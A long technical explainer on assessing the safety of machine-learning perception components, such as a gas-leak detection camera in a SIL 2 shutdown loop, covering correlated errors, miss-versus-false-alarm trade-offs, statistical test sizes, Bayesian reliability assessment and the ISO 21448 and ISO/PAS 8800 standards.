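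The braking system comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). According to Pai, they required only five detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image, using a Poisson distribution with limited justification. With those values, the binomial formula gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the allocation.

The derivation assumes that the camera works and stays calibrated, that images arrive uncorrupted and in order, that earlier processing adds nothing misleading, and that no other object in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. It also leaves out false detections, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The assumption that the network's errors on the 12 images are independent has the largest effect on the numbers.

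### How much depends on independence

Suppose that a more forgiving rule requires only three detections among 12 images, and that the network misses the hazard in each image with probability 0.2. The system misses about 4.5 events in a million if the errors are independent, but one in five if they coincide completely, so that the network detects the hazard in all 12 images or in none.

Even partly correlated errors can ruin the result. In the middle row below, the network misses 1% of events in every image of the event. Its errors on all other events are independent from image to image, and its average miss rate per image stays the same.

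| Errors within a window | Miss rate 0.2, three detections needed | Miss rate 0.1, six detections needed (Pai) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0000045 | 0.00005 |
| 1% of events invisible throughout, otherwise independent | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Coincide completely | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the middle row, nearly all missed events are the invisible ones, so the confirmation rule and the miss rate per image hardly matter. A result of 0.01 would be twice the leak detector's allowance of 0.005.

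Pai accepts that consecutive images are not independent. It assumes independence only to help set the requirements, and says engineers must verify the finished component on realistic, dependent sequences. This works if they check the limit on missed signs directly. If they check only the limit per image, a network could pass and still miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allocation. Pai also describes requirements derived from random errors as the tolerable worst case, but errors that occur together are clearly worse.

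The limit per image can also reject a good network. Suppose a network always misses a sign in the first four images, when the sign is still small, and always detects it in the next eight. Its miss rate per image is 33%, but it detects every sign by the fifth image.

### Why neighbouring images share errors

Twelve images taken within about a second show almost the same scene, with the object at nearly the same distance, in the same light, and behind the same dirt on the lens. A network with fixed parameters will usually make the same mistake on nearly identical inputs.

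Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, measured the effect of dependence between errors on the recognition of German traffic signs. Their network misclassified 7.89% of individual images. After ten images of the same sign, a majority vote was still wrong 3.69% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time. They had artificially added rain, darkness, dirt and other defects to the images and kept most of them constant during each approach to a sign, so their design produced part of the dependence. Keeping the defects constant seems realistic, because rain and a dirty lens do not change from one image to the next.

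Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a laser-scanning detector that followed a distant car and then lost it for three time steps, probably because of the distance and because black surfaces absorb laser light. A tracking program that assumed independent misses, each with a probability of 5%, would have reduced its estimate that the car existed from 99.9% to 11%. If the program had allowed for persistent misses, the estimate would still have been 87.5%.

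In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of each continuous period without detection affected collisions much more than the average detection rate did. A car with a low detection rate could still avoid a crash if these periods were short.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) do a similar derivation in *The missing link* for a self-driving car approaching a stopped vehicle. They calculate that a crash requires at least 14 missed frames out of a maximum of 55. In ordinary traffic, where at most 6.7% of frames are missed, the binomial formula limits the chance of a dangerous sequence to about 1 in 87,000. In crowded scenes, where the limit per frame is 11%, that bound rises to about 1 in 490. The limit per frame less than doubles, but the bound per approach rises about 180-fold, so even a small error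 in the estimated miss rate matters. Salay and colleagues consider it appropriate to treat misses in different frames as independent for typical cars, but they expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to probably keep missing it.

A longer window helps a leak detector only if something changes during it, such as a gust moving the plume in front of a better background. If the camera can't detect that type of gas, an hour of video is no better than a second. The requirement should therefore limit missed leaks rather than missed images, and testers should score complete leaks. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, 2026) follows this approach by using whole recordings for its main comparisons. This makes the sample much smaller, with only 86 unsafe events for each configuration in the early-warning analysis.

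### Trading misses for spurious trips

Engineers can reduce misses by lowering the score at which the network reports gas, without improving the network itself. This also causes more spurious trips, set off by steam, shadows and exhaust fumes.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) measures this trade-off in a small network that monitors a car's object detector and raises an alarm when the detector has probably missed something. The test used 6,019 laser scans, 918 of which contained a miss.

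| Share of the detector's misses that the monitor catches | Share of good scans that cause a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | 92% to 95%, depending on the version |

The task is difficult and the monitor is not very good at it. A competent leak detector should do much better, but the last few per cent of leaks would probably still be the hardest to catch. A limit on misses is also not enough by itself. One simple baseline in the experiment caught 98% of the detector's misses, but only because it raised an alarm on 99% of the good scans.

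The confirmation rule involves the same trade-off. Suppose a leak camera takes one image a second, the system evaluates separate blocks of 12, and the network wrongly reports gas in 5% of images without gas. If those errors are independent and six detections in a block trigger a shutdown, the plant has a spurious trip about every 12 days. If only three are required, it has about 140 a day. A shutdown loop is particularly sensitive to false alarms because it monitors an uneventful scene all year.

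False detections persist too, so a window removes them less reliably than this calculation suggests. In an example from Motro and Ghosh, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together looked like a vehicle for several time steps. At a gas plant, a steam vent that looks like a leak in one image will probably also look like a leak in the next 11 images.

In a car, a false detection can be dangerous. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for automatic braking, rates a missed pedestrian as very severe and also treats "ghost braking" as potentially fatal because the driver could not counteract it. At a gas plant, frequent trips may lead operators to switch the detector off.

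Yatbaz and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold according to the relative cost of misses and false alarms. A SIL 2 function leaves less room for this trade-off, because the PFD budget fixes the acceptable miss rate first. If the threshold that meets that rate causes too many trips, the owner needs a better network or a different design. The threshold may also need rechecking when conditions change. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a detector that keeps false detections below a limit in one condition also does so in another at the same threshold.

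### Why accuracy, precision and F1 do not answer the question

Developers often summarise a classifier in a single score, and the common scores all mix or omit something that the safety function needs.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. If a test set contains 100 leaks and 9,900 quiet clips, a network that never reports gas is 99% accurate. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a similar problem in medical grading, where about 70% of test cases belong to the lowest grade, so a system can score well while handling serious cases badly. The paper's main safety measure is instead the rate at which the system misses critical cases.

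Precision is the share of alarms that are real. It does not count leaks that cause no alarm, and it depends heavily on how rare leaks are. If a plant has one leak every ten years and one spurious trip a year, its detector's precision is at most 9%, which the owner might find quite acceptable.

F1 combines precision and recall, which is the share of real leaks detected:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

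F1 weights precision and recall equally. A detector with 99.5% recall and 80% precision has an F1 of 0.89, and so does one with 80% recall and 99.5% precision. The first misses one leak in 200, which just about fits the PFD budget, while the second misses one in five. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that optimising F1 implies no preference between precision and recall. A shutdown function has to favour recall, because its PFD budget limits the fraction of leaks it can miss.

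Recall comes closest to what the budget requires, since one minus recall is the miss rate. But Salay and colleagues object that ordinary recall includes harmless misses, such as a car far away, so they count only misses that could contribute to a crash. For the gas plant, this means counting only leaks large enough to be dangerous, weighted by how often each kind occurs.

Operating records also need to separate false alarms from misses. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor, with two false alarms and two misses. The overall error rate is 0.008%, but if only 20 of those decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 10% of them. They show that records that count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic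 conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) likewise counts only the dangerous kind of misclassification when it compares a classifier with the SIL limits.

A workable requirement for the leak detector would therefore set two limits. Under the plant's operational profile, the network and its confirmation rule together may miss at most one leak in 200 and cause no more than an agreed number of spurious trips a year. Both limits must hold at the same threshold.

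## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

The gas-leak network may miss at most one leak in 200, a probability of 0.005, if the whole shutdown loop is to stay within SIL 2. Engineers can check this by testing the network on leaks it has never seen and counting the misses. The network could do well on a short test by luck, so the strength of the claim depends on how many leaks the test includes.

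### Counting leaks without a miss

If the network misses each leak independently with probability p, it detects n leaks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose n large enough that a network at the limit would probably miss at least one. For a confidence level C, the condition is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, n is close to 3/p, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3.

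| Limit on the miss probability | Where the limit comes from | Leaks without a miss, 95% confidence | Leaks without a miss, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.005 | The network's share of the SIL 2 loop | 598 | 919 |
| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence here means a system worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a system that passes is good enough need not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such systems usually are.

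Even a good network can easily fail this test. One that misses one leak in 1,000, a fifth of the allowed rate, has only a 55% chance of detecting all 598 leaks. To pass 95% of the time, a network would have to miss no more than about one leak in 11,700. A developer who aims for exactly one miss in 200 has about a 95% chance of failing.

Testers can allow for a miss by planning a longer test. The calculation then adds the probability of exactly one miss to the probability of none:

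(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For p = 0.005, this requires 947 leaks with at most one miss, or 1,258 with at most two. Testers have to choose the plan before they start. Suppose they plan for 598 leaks, see one miss and then extend the test to 947. The extension gives an inadequate network a second chance to pass, so a network exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Rates per hour and the infeasibility results

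For a function that operates continuously, the matching calculation uses hours of operation. With a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the probability of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ requires about 3/λ hours without a failure.

| Level | Limit on dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
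| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 |

A hundred identical units could finish the SIL 2 test in about three and a half years. The SIL 3 test would take them 34 years, and the product would probably be obsolete by then.

Aircraft software faces even stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

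Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment on six programs and estimated that exposing the last bug that needed fixing would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so later fixes remove rarer bugs and improve reliability less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

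These arguments rule out testing as proof of failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour, which covers SIL 3 and SIL 4 in continuous mode. They apply much less to a function that rarely has to act, because testers can create demands instead of waiting for them. Butler and Finelli calculated the test time for the same 10⁻⁹ target if each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives an input once a month would need only 16 days. They warn that the second figure is optimistic, since slow systems usually take longer to run each test and somebody must check whether each answer was right.

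The leak detector is a system of the second kind. If a plant has one leak every ten years and the network misses one in 200, it misses one leak every 2,000 years, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ misses per hour. Nobody could confirm that rate by watching the plant. But a team that released gas on purpose five times a day could produce 598 leaks in four months.

The lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny ever setting a hard limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, though other engineers often cite them for one. The software-based primary protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had a target of 10⁻³ failures per demand, which 4,603 failure-free tests could support at 99% confidence. The protection system of a later British reactor design had a target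 of 10⁻⁹, which would take about three billion failure-free tests to support at 95% confidence.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing and highly recommends it for safety validation at SIL 4, but Part 7 states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The standard therefore recommends the tests most strongly at the level where they are hardest to complete.

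### Using what the assessor already knows

The count of 598 does not account for what the assessor knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure probabilities, and updates it with the test results. When a test produces few failures or none, the resulting estimate depends heavily on the prior's shape, which hardly anyone can justify in detail.

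Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states two beliefs:

- the probability θ that the system already meets an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p in the claim;
- the lowest failure probability that is realistic for such a system.

Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test. If there were no failures, this worst case has only two points. It puts θ at ε, the poorest value that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Bayes' theorem then gives:

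Confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to self-driving cars. They set the limit at the human rate of 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles and the goal at a rate 100 times lower. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs only 69 million, while one who starts at 10% needs 476 million.

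For the leak network, suppose the goal is one miss in 2,000 leaks. The same formula gives the following counts.

| Belief before testing that the network meets the goal | Leaks without a miss for 95% confidence in 0.005 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 166 |
| 50% | 653 |
| 10% | 1,140 |

The saving depends on having a good reason for the 90%. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying it with simple backup systems that do not use machine learning and can be verified by established methods. A network that commands a valve on its own has no such backup. Its developer might point to similar networks with a long record at similar plants, but for a new kind of detector, 10% may well be more realistic.

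One miss can also cancel the reduction in testing. If the assessor in the first row considers a miss probability below one in 100,000 unrealistic, a single miss raises the total number of leaks required by the worst-case calculation from 166 to 1,393, which is more than the classical 947. If the assessor had allowed for a miss probability of zero, no number of later successes would be enough, because the worst-case prior would put all of its favourable belief on a perfect network, which the miss has ruled out.

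The worst case also depends on the claim being assessed. Zhao and colleagues show that a prior can be cautious about a limit on the failure rate but too optimistic about the average failure rate. An assessor who changes the claim therefore has to redo the calculation.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a different claim, about the probability that the software will handle its next m demands without a failure. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into ranges and assigns a probability to each range. Their theorem then gives the worst-case prior after any number of successes and failures. In one example, they used three ranges and required a 99% probability of handling the next 46 demands. They compared the result with an older calculation that used a uniform prior, which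 treats every failure probability from zero to one as equally likely.

| Failures seen | Total demands needed, uniform prior | Total demands needed, worst-case prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 39,294 to 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 to 62,567 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 to 256,362 |

The figures in the last column vary with the boundary between the second and third ranges. The roughly tenfold increase when no failures occur partly reflects the assessor's low initial confidence in the software. To match the uniform prior, Salako and Muhammad gave the software at most a 0.01% chance of having a failure probability below 0.0001. An assessor with good evidence from development would start with much more confidence.

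A single failure can make the claim impossible to recover. In this example, that happens if the boundary lies above about 0.0002, because the stated beliefs then cannot support any failure probability below the boundary. In their older calculation, Littlewood and Wright show that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero.

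### Records that leave out the kind of failure

Missing detail in an operating log can also distort these calculations. Salako and Muhammad (2026) measured this effect for a car's safety monitor when the log does not separate misses from false alarms. Their hypothetical assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor meets a target of about one error in 10 billion decisions. The monitor then makes n₁ decisions without an error, which gives the assessor 95% confidence in a looser limit. It makes an error on the next decision, and Salako and Muhammad ask how many further correct decisions would restore the 95% confidence.

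Ignoring the kind of error makes no difference before the error occurs, but it can greatly change how much testing is needed afterwards. With n₁ at about 900 billion, an assessor who considers the kind of error needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignores it. In another version, the assessor who considers it can never regain confidence.

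The second result arises because the assessor is sure that the monitor's total error rate is above zero, but has not ruled out that good monitors make only one kind of error. If the monitor has just raised a false alarm, the worst case is that good monitors never raise false alarms, which would mean this one is bad. The assessor can rule this out with evidence that even good monitors sometimes make both kinds of error.

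When a log does not record whether each error was a miss or a false alarm, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible split between the two and using the lowest resulting confidence. The same reasoning applies to a leak detector, although it will never make billions of decisions about real leaks.

### When the tests are not independent

The figure of 598 holds only if the test results are independent. Suppose testers release gas 60 times and cut ten clips from each release. If the network detects the leak in either all ten clips of a release or none, the 600 clips count as only 60 tests. Sixty successes support an upper limit of 4.9% on the miss probability, almost ten times the allowance.

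Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor be unsure whether tests are independent. The unknowns in their model are the probability of failure and the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If these are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a failure probability of 0.0001 then has a 0.9999 probability of passing any number of tests, so tests after the first provide no further evidence.

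In their examples, assessors who see no reason for doubt become steadily more confident as failure-free tests accumulate. Assessors who give just a 5% probability to clustered results gain confidence at first, but then lose almost all of it as the tests continue.

The same thing can happen with the leak network. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the network misses at most one leak in 2,000, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the results are clustered. In the worst case, the assessor's confidence that the network meets the 0.005 limit changes as follows.

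| Leaks detected without a miss | Worst-case confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 98% |
| 2,000 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 38% |

A network that misses one leak in 2,000 should miss about five in a test of 10,000 leaks. If it misses none, the assessor has to consider that the test may not be able to detect misses. Perhaps all the test leaks were easy, or the scoring program failed to record the misses.

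Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examine two situations in which confidence does not collapse. In one, the software may have no faults. A faultless system would produce a perfect test record, so confidence rises as the record grows and then levels off. With a 70% prior belief that the software is faultless and a 5% belief in clustering, their formula caps confidence at about 93%. This argument may help with a nuclear protection system that has a few hundred lines of simple logic, but it can't help much with a neural network. Salako and Zhao likewise do not expect machine learning software in cars to be free of faults.

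In the other situation, the software has failed a few times. A failure followed by successes shows that the test results are not all the same, which rules out the most pessimistic explanation. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after far more successful tests.

The size of the effect depends strongly on the assessor's beliefs. In one example with 100,000 failure-free tests, the limit the assessor could claim with 99% confidence was 0.000047 under independence. A 0.35% belief in clustering raised it to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. In the table above, however, the 1% doubt makes little difference after 1,000 leaks. The leak network's test should therefore be long enough to support the claim, and the testers should spend the rest of their effort varying the releases and checking the scoring.

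### Simulated and deliberately difficult leaks

Hundreds of real gas releases are expensive and sometimes dangerous, so developers will want to simulate some. A program can calculate how a plume spreads and draw it into infrared video of the plant, producing thousands of test leaks overnight. Littlewood and Strigini noted in their 2011 article that fast computers had made very long tests practical, but that the main doubt now concerned the simulator and the test oracle, the procedure that determines whether each answer was right.

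More simulated tests do not reduce that doubt. If there is a 10% chance that the simulated plumes are easier to detect than real ones, that chance is still 10% after a million successes on simulated plumes. The developer can reduce it by staging real releases, simulating the same releases and comparing the network's results on both. A fair number of the real releases must be hard for the network to detect, since almost any simulator will match reality on large, obvious plumes.

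Staged releases also let testers concentrate on difficult conditions. Suppose fog is present in 2% of a plant's real leaks. A representative sample of 598 would include about 12 foggy leaks, too few to learn much. The team therefore stages 300 leaks in fog and 300 in other weather, and the network misses ten of the foggy ones and none of the others. Its raw miss rate is 10 in 600, or 1.7%, more than three times the allowance. To estimate the miss rate at the plant, the team has to weight each result by how often its condition occurs:

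0.02 × 10/300 + 0.98 × 0/300 = 0.0007

This is well below 0.005, but it is only an estimate. Even if the network had missed nothing, the 600 leaks would support an upper limit no lower than about 0.0097, because almost all real leaks occur without fog and the team tested only 300 of those. Oversampling therefore helps find weaknesses, but it is a poor way to reduce the total number of tests.

The weights are also uncertain. If fog is present in 20% of real leaks, the same ten misses contribute 0.0067 and exceed the allowance on their own. If the team forgets to weight the results, many easy releases could hide the problem completely.

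### Proven in use

IEC 61508 also recognises "proven in use" arguments, in which a product's record in earlier operation supports a reliability claim. Real operation has an important advantage over tests because the demands are genuine, but a leak detector faces very few of them. At one leak per plant every ten years, 598 leaks would take about 6,000 plant-years, or 600 plants running the same network for a decade. Years without a leak show how often the detector trips for no reason, but not how often it misses a leak.

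Misses are also the hardest events to record. If the detector fails to notice a small leak and the gas blows away, the log has no record of the leak. The owner needs an independent way to find leaks, such as regular inspections with handheld instruments, because otherwise even a poor detector can have no recorded misses.

The new site may also differ from the old ones. Zhao and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, enough for 95% confidence in its safety there, and then moves to another city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no more test miles. At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in the first city. The requirement is higher because the assessor had strong reason to expect the car to be safe in the first city,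 but is only moderately confident that the second is no more dangerous.

An owner who wants to use records from other gas plants has the same problem. If the earlier plants were in a dry climate and the new one is on a wet coast, even a perfect record adds little evidence unless the owner can show that rain does not make leaks harder to detect. Changes to the network can also make earlier records less relevant.

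### Whether the test leaks are representative

These numbers hold only if the test leaks resemble the ones the plant will have. Sceptics object that nobody can show this for events that happen once in ten years. The history of safety claims supports their caution. In the 2025 slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini observes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities "are so often wrong". Some respected practitioners have rejected reliability figures for software design faults altogether.

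Littlewood and Strigini disagree with that conclusion. In 1993, they acknowledged that representative tests are not always easy to create, but pointed to industrial experience in which later operation confirmed the predictions. In 2011, they argued that probability is the natural way to express doubt about a system, and that a calculation is useful even when it shows little ground for confidence. They also criticised the alternative of relying on recommended practices, and were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still had not agreed what following those practices allowed them to claim about a system's reliability.

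For modest targets, testers can partly avoid the objection by not relying on an exact operational profile. Suppose they divide leaks into five types, by size, gas and weather, and the network detects all 598 test leaks of each type. If its overall miss rate were above 0.005, its miss rate on at least one type would be too, and it would have had less than a 5% chance of detecting every test leak of that type. The claim therefore holds for any mixture of the five types. This approach takes 2,990 leaks instead of 598, and the leaks within each type still have to be independent and typical of that type.

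That is a large programme for a single plant but realistic for a manufacturer that sells to hundreds, especially if a well-checked simulator can supply some of the leaks. For SIL 3, the same approach would need almost 15,000 leaks even if the whole 0.001 limit were allotted to misses, and most manufacturers would probably give up.

SIL 1 requires much less testing. If the owner allows the network a miss probability of 0.05, 59 leaks of each type are enough, or 295 in total. A manufacturer could stage those in a few months, using real gas and an independent instrument to confirm each release. The test would still not cover any type of leak left off the list.

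## When nothing is broken but the model still misses

A leak camera with a clean lens, working electronics and bug-free software can still miss gas on a foggy morning, because the plume barely shows in the picture and the network outputs "no gas". This is a performance limitation, a shortfall in what a function can perceive or decide that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. The car industry has a separate standard for such shortfalls, ISO 21448.

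### Why the car industry has two standards

ISO 26262, the automotive variant of IEC 61508, defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Developers therefore start from a specification of what the car should do and guard against departures from it. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) give the example of potholes in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. If nobody specified that the car should slow down for potholes, hitting one at full speed doesn't count as a malfunction, so the analysis doesn't cover it.

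A camera-based perception system can make errors even when its specification is complete. Suppose a car has to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. Developers can keep improving the system, but some new combination of light, clothing and weather may always cause it to fail. Under ISO 26262, developers are expected to fix every error they find. Werling and colleagues conclude that the standard is poorly suited to components with a small error rate that nobody can remove.

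*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) addresses these hazards. ISO defines this kind of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These may lie in the specification, as with the forgotten pothole, or in performance, as when a detector can't make out a pedestrian in heavy rain. According to the standard's introduction, such problems are particularly relevant to machine learning. A preliminary version appeared in 2019. The 2022 edition, which ISO is now reviewing, extended the scope to all levels of driving automation.

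### ISO 21448 step by step

The standard's central concept is the triggering condition. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the automotive standards body ASAM, defines this as a specific condition of a driving scenario that initiates a system reaction, possibly leading to a hazardous event. For example, suppose a detector can't separate a pedestrian from glare (the insufficiency). This does no harm at noon, but when low sun shines into the camera (the triggering condition), the car doesn't brake (the hazardous behaviour).

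The work proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Developers describe the intended function and the conditions in which it should work.
2. They identify how its behaviour could cause harm and set an acceptance criterion, a limit on the risk that may remain.
3. They search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and judge whether the system responds acceptably to each.
4. If it doesn't, they improve the system, restrict its use or hand control to the driver, and then update the description from step 1.
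5. They test the known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones.
6. They decide whether to release the function, and they keep monitoring it on the road.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas. The examples here are for the leak camera.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a large plume on a dry day, which the network detects | Area 2: a plume in front of a wall at the same temperature, which the network missed in a test |
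| Unknown | Area 4: a condition nobody has considered, which the network handles anyway | Area 3: a condition nobody has considered, in which the network misses the leak |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates simulated layouts, such as narrow passages and cluttered spaces, and flags those in which a navigation system violates its safety limits. A newly flagged layout moves from area 3 to area 2. Once engineers find a remedy and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, it moves to area 1.

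The acceptance criterion determines when developers can stop. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives a common version for cars: the remaining risk must be no greater than that of a competent human driver or of the system being replaced. Developers then break this down into measurable targets for each class of scenario. After release, they must also check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains.

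The criterion in *When and How Severely* (2026) has two parts, a sensor noise limit for each of six driving scenarios and a limit on how often a learned driving model's errors fall into the two most severe classes. A single noise limit would have been needlessly strict for four of the scenarios. The limit on severe errors matters because two kinds of disturbance can cause the same average error while one of them causes dangerous errors much more often.

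### Steam, fog, low contrast and an unfamiliar gas

ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, so a gas plant can borrow its method but can't claim compliance. The leak camera's intended function is to make the valve close whenever a dangerous plume appears in view. Its hazardous behaviour is usually failing to act, although a spurious trip can also be dangerous. The PFD budget already sets the acceptance criterion by allowing the network to miss one leak in 200.

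| Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Hazardous behaviour | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam drifts across the view | Steam and gas can look alike in infrared | Spurious trip, or a missed leak behind the steam | Move the camera or add a second viewpoint |
| Fog | Droplets weaken the infrared signal on its way to the camera | Miss, especially at long range | Mount cameras closer to the flanges |
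| Low thermal contrast | Gas at the same temperature as its background is almost invisible | Miss in every image | Put a heated panel behind the likely leak points |
| Unfamiliar gas | The camera's filter or the training data covers only other gases | Miss | Restrict the operating domain to listed gases |

More training data would help with some of these conditions but not others. If the plume and the wall behind it have the same temperature, the picture contains almost no information about the gas, and no network can recover it. A network trained to ignore steam will cause fewer spurious trips, but it may also miss gas that leaks next to a steam vent.

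Restricting use is also harder for a shutdown loop than for a car. A car's self-driving mode can be disabled in fog, but a flange can leak in any weather. If 2% of leaks occur in fog and the owner doesn't claim that the camera detects leaks in those conditions, the loop has no protection for 2% of its demands, four times the network's allowance. The owner would need to use another detector in fog or stop the compressor whenever fog came in.

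Suppose that, after these improvements, tests give the following illustrative results.

| Condition | Share of leaks | Miss rate in that condition | Contribution to the miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 3% | 4% | 0.0012 |
| Fog | 2% | 3% | 0.0006 |
| Low thermal contrast | 1% | 10% | 0.0010 |
| Unfamiliar gas | 0.1% | 100% | 0.0010 |
| None of these | 93.9% | 0.04% | 0.0004 |
| All known conditions | 100% | | 0.0042 |

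The known conditions use up most of the 0.005 allowance, leaving 0.0008 for area 3. The unfamiliar gas contributes as much as low thermal contrast even though it is ten times rarer, because the network misses it every time.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both car standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary kind of standard. It builds on ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and on ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers AI unrelated to perceiving the surroundings, such as a model that optimises an engine.

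Its first addition is a causal model that links AI errors to their root causes and classifies the errors by their effect on safety. For the leak camera, a causal chain might start with a person who labels faint winter plumes as "no leak". The network learns to ignore them, a real leak occurs on a cold morning, and the valve stays open. Engineers can intervene at several points in this chain, including long before anyone trains the network.

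Data has its own lifecycle, in which developers analyse how a dataset could make the system unsafe, write requirements for the dataset, and then design, build, verify, validate and maintain it. To verify the leak dataset, for example, they would check that it contains 300 clips of each listed gas at each distance. To validate it, they would ask whether 300 clips and those gases were the right choice for this plant.

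Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers have to build an assurance argument for each project, combining numerical targets with qualitative reasoning. The standard doesn't prescribe in detail what makes an AI system safe enough, because applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. An annex in ISO's August 2024 draft gives a pattern for arguments about supervised learning, with points where developers justify their confidence in a particular assumption, inference or piece of evidence.

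The specification leaves hazard analysis to other standards. Werling and colleagues object that it therefore assumes somebody has already turned the risk limit for the whole car into error rates for the AI component, which is the difficult part. They also find ISO 21448 vague on how to do this. This conversion is easier for a shutdown loop, because its PFD limit applies to one function and engineers can divide it among a few parts.

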